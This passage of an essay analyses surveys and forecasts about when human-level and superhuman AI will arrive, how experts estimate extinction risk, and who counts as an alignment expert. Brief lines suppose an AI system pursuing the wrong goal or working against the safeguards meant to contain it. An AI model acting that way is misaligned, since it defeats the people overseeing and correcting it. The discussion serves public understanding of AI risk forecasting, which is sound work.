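The largest framing effect in these surveys, meaning a change in answers caused by the wording of the question, appears in the last two columns of the table. Jobs consist of tasks, so once HLMI exists, machines can presumably do every job too. Full automation of labour, which AI Impacts defines as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, should therefore come no later than HLMI. But in December 2024 researchers put full automation at 2098, 56 years after their 2042 date for HLMI.

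Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers to the two questions differ, but they point out that the questions were introduced differently. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well base the final answer on it, while someone asked about "every task" may picture a fairly typical task. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, though some respondents may have considered it anyway.

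News reports tend to quote the HLMI date, but it isn't clear why anyone should prefer it. The choice of date greatly changes the estimated chance that alignment will be solved before superhuman AI arrives. Under the formula from the previous section, with the same spreads, no correlation and an invented median wait of 20 years for alignment, that chance is 47% if the median wait for superhuman AI is 18 years and 85% if it is 74 years. The 18-year and 74-year figures come from the same survey and seem to describe nearly the same event.

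A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half the respondents how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so the two halves should hold roughly the same beliefs. The published date averages both sets of answers.

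Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, then extended the trend assuming no acceleration. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the direct estimate of 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This mildly supports the earlier dates, but each projection covers only one research area and is little evidence of when the hardest remaining job will be automated.

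The changes between rounds are easier to trust than the dates. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions match those of 2016 and 2022, so any bias from the wording should be similar each time. In 2023, even the version of the question that produces later dates gave 34 years, less than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. Researchers clearly came to expect HLMI sooner, but how soon they expect it remains uncertain by decades.

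### What the same researchers say about alignment

Grace and colleagues don't report asking researchers by what year alignment will be solved, so their results don't show which of the four combinations of views described earlier any respondent holds. They did ask how important and how hard researchers think the problem is.

AI Impacts describes Stuart Russell's 2014 concern that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A machine may achieve the stated goal at the expense of things nobody thought to mention. In the 2023 round, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Compared with other problems in AI, 36% rated it harder and 21% much harder. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Ratings of its importance, urgency and difficulty had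 risen since 2016.

People who expect HLMI in the 2040s or later can reasonably call a problem important and unusually hard, yet no more worth working on now than other problems, especially if they doubt that today's systems resemble the ones that will cause trouble. Muehlhauser drew the opposite conclusion from similar beliefs. The survey doesn't show how many respondents had weighed starting early against waiting. In 2023, only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

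Two survey questions about whether AI will explain itself truthfully come closest to a dated forecast on alignment. In 2023 AI Impacts asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Sixty-one percent of respondents gave this less than a 40% chance, and about 20% gave it more than a 60% chance. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Truthful explanations would help people check an AI's work, and all three senses of "solved" depend to some extent on such checking. But an AI could truthfully explain that it was pursuing the wrong goal, so truthful explanations aren't the same as alignment.

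The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, and Portfolio gives 72% for December 2024. But in 2023, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

Researchers were evenly split over whether they wanted AI progress to speed up or slow down. In the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Faster and slower progress each got 34%, and 29% chose the current pace. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. All of these answers are now old, since researchers gave them nine months before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first of the models that made Leike more optimistic about alignment.

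### Extinction or permanent loss of power

The most quoted result comes from a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, which is higher because some people gave very large numbers. AI Impacts also used two variants of the question, one about humans being unable to control advanced AI and another limited to the next 100 years. Portfolio and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) both report that 1,489 people answered across the three versions, with a mean of 18.2%. Just over half gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

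The median answer to the main question was 5% in 2023 and doubled within a year, but researchers' estimates of the danger changed much less than that suggests. Many people give a round number, either 5% or 10%, and in 2023, 47% of those who got the main question already answered 10% or more. An increase of about three percentage points in that share was enough to double the median. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

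AI Impacts also asks researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer. As a group, researchers haven't reliably become more afraid of HLMI as they have come to expect it sooner.

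In 2023, the median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. Describing how the disaster would happen may make it easier to imagine. The difference between a 5% and a 10% median seems to be within the range that wording can produce.

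These numbers also measure something broader than a failure of alignment. The main question covers any route from AI to catastrophe, including people using obedient AI to kill or dominate others. It also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, counts this combination among its weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025). Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and she thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of what people have in mind. The results are often misquoted as showing that researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction.

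### A survey that asked for the main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and got a seemingly very different result. In answer to an open question, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. The group thought that a few powerful people were drowning out the field's range of views. Tech Brew (2025) quotes them as saying that some of these people run AI companies, some are "evangelists for the technology", and some are self-proclaimed experts.

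The two surveys don't contradict each other, since a person's main concern need not be the worst outcome they consider possible. A researcher may think there is a 10% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity at some point, and be almost certain that it will fill the internet with misinformation before then. That researcher might well name misinformation as their main concern. In the same group of 100 people, 51 could give catastrophe at least a 10% chance and 3 could name it as their main concern.

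AI Impacts' own data fit this explanation, since the respondents whose median was 10% also ranked everyday harms higher. In the latest round, which asked about worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figures were 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals.

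The question format also affects the answers. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, but when asked for a probability, they give a number even if they have hardly considered the subject. Both formats seem reasonable to me as long as readers keep their purposes apart. The London figure is better evidence of what researchers spend time worrying about, while the AI Impacts figure is better evidence of whether they would dismiss the danger if someone raised it.

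Grace notes that the London survey had a 4% response rate and excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires, so it isn't obviously the more representative of the two.

### Criticism of the wording and the sample

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking about extinction in this way promotes alarm. It connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Critics of the movement think its interest in speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

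The best evidence for the objection comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which both Grace and colleagues and the AI Impacts FAQ discuss. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way. If AI researchers reacted like that, a median of 5% or 10% would mean very little.

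Grace doubts that respondents who meant a tiny probability would answer 5%. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave far more than 5%, and it is unlikely that all of them meant tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. This is weaker evidence than the other points, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

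Much of the FAQ addresses a different suspicion, that worried people are more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid people about $50 to answer, which should attract some who don't care about the subject. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because extinction came up. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks before any mention of extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, Grace found that the median was still 5%.

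This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but a weaker answer to the charge about wording. Every version of the question mentions extinction, so agreement between the versions can't show what researchers would say if nobody had suggested the idea.

A milder bias is still possible, since 85–90% of the researchers invited never reply. Discussing *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposed that concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones. The share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would then be about 20% instead of the reported 40%, which he called a significant revision. The same assumption would cut the latest round's figure from 51% to 26%. Threefold is probably too high because the invitation was vague, but even then about a quarter of researchers would put the risk at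 10% or more.

Known differences in who responds could skew survey results in different directions. In 2023, women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the forecast dates too early.

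AI Impacts thought that staff of the frontier companies were probably under-represented in its latest survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws respondents. These staff see the newest models first, but they may also have a financial interest in believing that those models will succeed. Including more of them would probably make the average forecast date earlier, though it's hard to say whether it would be more accurate.

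### How the choice of experts changes the answer

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013 for their survey *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the effect of sampling easy to see. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than AI Impacts' HLMI.

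| Group | Answered | Median date for a 50% chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

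The dates differ by only ten years, but the AGI conference participants gave an existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most cited authors did. They also had the highest response rate and made up 42% of all respondents. The combined median was 2040, the same as their own, although the medians of the other three groups were all 2048 or later. The survey's 2040 figure therefore largely reflects the views of people who had chosen to attend a conference on building AGI.

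Self-selection can have an even larger effect on estimates of danger. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts question on extinction and disempowerment. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience's interest in the topic likely explains much of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the wording had changed slightly and more than two years had passed.

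Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a more recent poll, which has few advantages other than being up to date. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints that had not been peer-reviewed. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI, defined as matching a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than 25. Just over half thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

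These dates are far earlier than AI Impacts' 2042, but the poll's bar for AGI is much lower than HLMI, and nearly two years of progress separate the answers. The 22.3% who think AGI exists are only 23 of 103 respondents, and even if the sample were perfectly random, chance alone could move that figure by about eight points in either direction. The poll was also held online, weeks after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, so it may have attracted people with strong feelings about the pace of development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to cover the same poll and reports that more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, well above the 34% who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' latest round. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the poll can't establish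 that it did, because the question was different and the sample was so small.

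## Whose forecasts of AI progress have held up

People who run surveys about the future of AI rarely go back to check who was right. Since 2022, though, several groups have made forecasts about AI precise enough to score, and the outcomes of some are now known. The results give a fair idea of who can predict AI one to three years ahead, but it's much less clear whether the same people can predict superhuman AI.

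### What each group can see

Academic machine-learning researchers know from experience how methods fail. But most work in one narrow area, few practise forecasting, and they usually can't use a company's best model until it is released.

Staff of frontier companies see unreleased models, which can greatly change their view of how fast AI is progressing. In November 2026 METR published the results of 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It saw test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three better than anything the public had used, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors). From about October 2025 the scores rose faster than before. METR estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using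 AI to speed up its own development*. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who had only the released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

Insiders' financial interest in fast progress may make their predicted dates too early, but insiders can also underestimate progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models were doubling the pace of research progress. METR's best guess for October was close to a doubling.

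Specialist forecasters study AI progress full time and build explicit models of it. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project, a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Outsiders can inspect the assumptions in these models, but changing one assumption can move the predicted dates by years.

Superforecasters have been accurate on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, and they habitually ask how often similar things have happened before. They have no inside information, and superhuman AI may have no good precedent. Anyone can enter a forecast on open platforms such as Metaculus and revise it as soon as news breaks, so the crowd's median can react quickly. That median also partly reflects who chose to take part.

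### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

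By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
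| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred. For the olympiad, the experts predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

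The experts did better on all four questions, but all four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. Someone who started out trusting both groups equally should then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the results amount to one surprise instead of four, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer the low end.

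The experts' better AI forecasts may owe something to a general tendency to expect faster technological progress, as well as to knowledge of AI. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on the climate questions, where it made their forecasts less accurate. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

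Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst participant groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

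### An expert panel and two early surprises

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Surveying this often lets the institute compare forecasts with events soon afterwards.

METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert expected the record at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Either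 median could still have proved accurate, but only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

The second surprise comes from mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

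If the result stands, it came very early in the period the experts were considering. That is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040. But if the chance was the same every year, 60% over about fifteen years is only about 6% a year, so the median expert would have thought success by late 2026 quite unlikely.

Panel members now expect more from AI than they did a year earlier, and the superforecasters' expectations have risen more than the experts'. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters also expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters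 had expected slower progress than the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. The 23% figure for rapid AI progress was widely reported, but it is misleading to call it the chance experts gave that scenario, as Gizmodo did. The institute later corrected its report. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a forum post, also objects that even the slowest scenario describes something close to AGI, so anyone who expected much less had no suitable answer.

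### How "AI 2027" compares with reality

Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, who isn't a neutral judge because he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that nearly all of it came true. The misses included US restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 instead of 2024, and AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy, which happened three years earlier than predicted.

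That scenario was "AI 2027", published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. Not all the authors thought this was the most likely course. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031.

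In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress overall moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was well behind the predicted pace, mainly because the team had come to think its starting estimate was too high.

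The 65% figure depends on judgement calls. It is an average over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, which the team considered less informative. Progress on METR's coding time horizon is on pace (1.04) when compared with a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but well behind (0.66) when compared with the faster curve they first published, which contained an error. The team made these choices while grading their own forecasts, but they published all the predictions and results, so readers can recalculate the average.

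They then adjusted the remaining dates in the scenario to match the slower pace. The scenario reached the start of 2027 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the same progress would take about 32 months, until December 2027. Events set at the end of 2027 would move to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

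Their forecasts have since moved considerably, first later and then earlier. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again.

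The largest change came in November 2026 with the group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update", which Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the team's forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The team gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which they call top-expert-dominating AI, would arrive before 2028.

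METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason. If METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, although this was the measure that had lagged in the team's grading. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. Zvi gives the superhuman researcher a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and thinks people who changed their minds because of the report should have done so months earlier.

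Lifland's dates moved four years later and then several years earlier within about eighteen months. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but the last move relied heavily on one report. METR guessed that about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. I'd treat the November dates as well-informed guesses that another similar report could move by years.

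### Forecasts that came too early

In late 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts, rates this prediction mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

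Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, a forecast the review also marks as false. If the Riemann proof holds up, he was wrong about the year and the model, but his date was much closer than the one the expert panel's answers suggested.

The deadlines for other company forecasts haven't all passed. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman thought AGI would probably come before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, Greenblatt tried to make that prediction testable and gave it about a 6% chance. He may well turn out right about the date, but Zvi reports that he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15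 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about twofold.

Lists of failed forecasts always make the early ones look worse, because their dates come due first. A forecast of AGI in 2050 can be proven wrong before 2050 only if AGI arrives early. The best available check on people with late dates is their record on intermediate steps like the olympiad, where many of them were badly wrong.

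### The newest dates compared

Frontier companies have mostly moved from forecasting general intelligence to forecasting the automation of their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the companies expect AI agents to run AI research without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028, according to the Indian Express.

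The newest date from an open crowd in the table below comes from an online survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey's 421 respondents as mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI.

| Group | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | HLMI, including physical work | 50% by 2042 |
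| Open survey by AI Digest | around the start of 2025 | HLMI | half of respondents expected it by 2030 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the panel's definition | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the panel's definition | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Frontier companies | 2026 | AI research without human involvement | 2027–2028 |
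| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. A system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The question is when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. A system that could run AI research on its own but couldn't match a good barrister wouldn't count, nor would one that cost ten times a barrister's fee.

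The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century. The panel's date forecasts assumed arrival before 2100, so multiplying them by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points puts the unconditional median around 2057. These figures are only approximate, because medians of separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

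The forecasts still differ widely after allowing for all this. The AI Futures Project's milestone is at least as hard as the panel's in most respects, since automating all white-collar work includes the work of the top experts. The group gives it about even odds of being reached before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR's report, which may explain part of the gap, but I doubt it explains most of it.

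### From benchmarks to superhuman AI

The AI Digest survey is the most direct test of whether accuracy on benchmarks supports a forecast of superhuman AI. Its respondents predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025, and their median prediction was very close on some tests. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a human expert baseline scores 1, the median prediction was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The median was too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

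Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 had generally forecast higher scores, but a year of results was not enough to show which group was more accurate.

Two people can also agree about every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. One important difference between them is how much they infer about progress towards AGI from benchmark scores. RE-Bench problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and goals that change halfway through. Correct benchmark forecasts,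 however many, can't settle whether Lifland or Erdil is right about how much the scores show.

The AI Digest respondents did worse at forecasting economic results, which might do more to settle the disagreement. Although they expected unusually fast progress, they predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. This counts against the view that models improve on tests without becoming much more useful, though companies can earn a lot from a system that is nowhere near superhuman.

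Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. Those estimates concerned danger rather than dates for superhuman AI, but the result is a reason to hesitate before choosing a long-range forecaster by short-range score. The success of simple trend lines is another reason. If extending a line does as well as an expert over three years, a good score mostly shows that the trend continued. Forecasts of superhuman AI depend heavily on whether progress will depart from the trend, either speeding up because AI accelerates its own development or slowing down because a needed resource runs short.

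Forecasters can say in advance which results would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median probability of such an acceleration would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. If AI beat humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, their estimates would hardly change, since many already expected that by 2027. Both groups therefore considered success at month-long research projects far more informative than success on the kind of benchmark that forecasters have predicted best.

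I'd still trust forecasters with a good benchmark record to predict time horizons or the automation of coding a year or two ahead, because those forecasts extend the same measurements. Forecasters in the tournament and on the panel also underestimated progress several times, which is a reason to move their later dates earlier, though nobody can say by how much. It isn't a reason to adopt the earliest dates, since "AI 2027" predicted faster progress through 2025 than actually occurred.

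The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

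## Who counts as an expert on alignment

People who forecast AI progress have at least a few past results by which others can judge them. Nobody has a comparable record on aligning superhuman AI, because no superhuman AI has existed yet. Alignment researchers can cite experiments, arguments and current models that behave well, but each of these is relevant to superhuman AI only if some further assumption holds.

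People can be experts on something nobody has done yet, though outsiders may struggle to tell who the experts are. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives an example in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. The nuclear physicists had never set off an atomic bomb either, but they had measured the reactions it depended on. Alignment researchers have no theory as well tested as the physicists' was, so they and their critics offer other credentials.

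### What each credential supports

Eminence in machine learning is good evidence that a person understands how today's systems learn, but it can't settle how hard alignment is, because the most eminent researchers disagree about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, put the probability of catastrophe below 1% in 2023. Field also quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that AI researchers mostly specialise in one branch of AI, and that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, so he has a stake in discounting his colleagues' opinions.

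Published alignment work shows that someone knows which methods people have tried and where they failed. But few people spend a career on a problem they consider imaginary, and some leave once they come to think it manageable. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit his safety job in December 2025 because he expected current strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. A poll of current alignment researchers would exclude him.

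People who train frontier models can watch a fault appear, change the training and see whether it goes away. They therefore know most about the behavioural sense of "solved", which concerns how current models act. But colleagues with similar access worry to different degrees. Jan Leike of Anthropic had grown more optimistic about alignment by January 2026. Scripps News reported in September 2026 that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The two positions are compatible, but a reader who heard only one would get a very different impression of what insiders think.

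Insiders also have money and careers at stake. Nielsen thinks it is too glib to explain the whole disagreement by self-interest, since many worried people have given up fortunes and the sceptics presumably want to stay alive. But he thinks companies tend to hire and keep safety staff whose beliefs suit the market, so a view can be common inside the companies without being right.

Engineers who work on the safety of reactors or aircraft know how much evidence, beyond successful tests, it takes to establish a failure rate that a regulator will accept. Stuart Russell applied that kind of standard in December 2025, when he said that companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people tolerate from nuclear reactors. The methods of safety engineering transfer less well when the component itself might work against the safeguard, as an AI system might but a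 valve would not. Security engineers do deal with opponents who plan, but so far those opponents have been human or not much cleverer than humans.

Philosophers and theorists can ask what a very capable system would do before anyone has built one, and whether a given definition of "solved" makes sense. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from faults in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which starts from the limit of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible today. The general sense of "solved" concerns AI of any capability, so it depends heavily on theory, but theorists are also the experts whose views are least often corrected by experiments.

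### What machine-learning researchers know about the subject

Field surveyed AI experts to find out how much they know about alignment and whether those who know more are more worried. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with around 100 doctoral students and about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. About 10% (111 people) replied. Most of the safety researchers among them came through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey.

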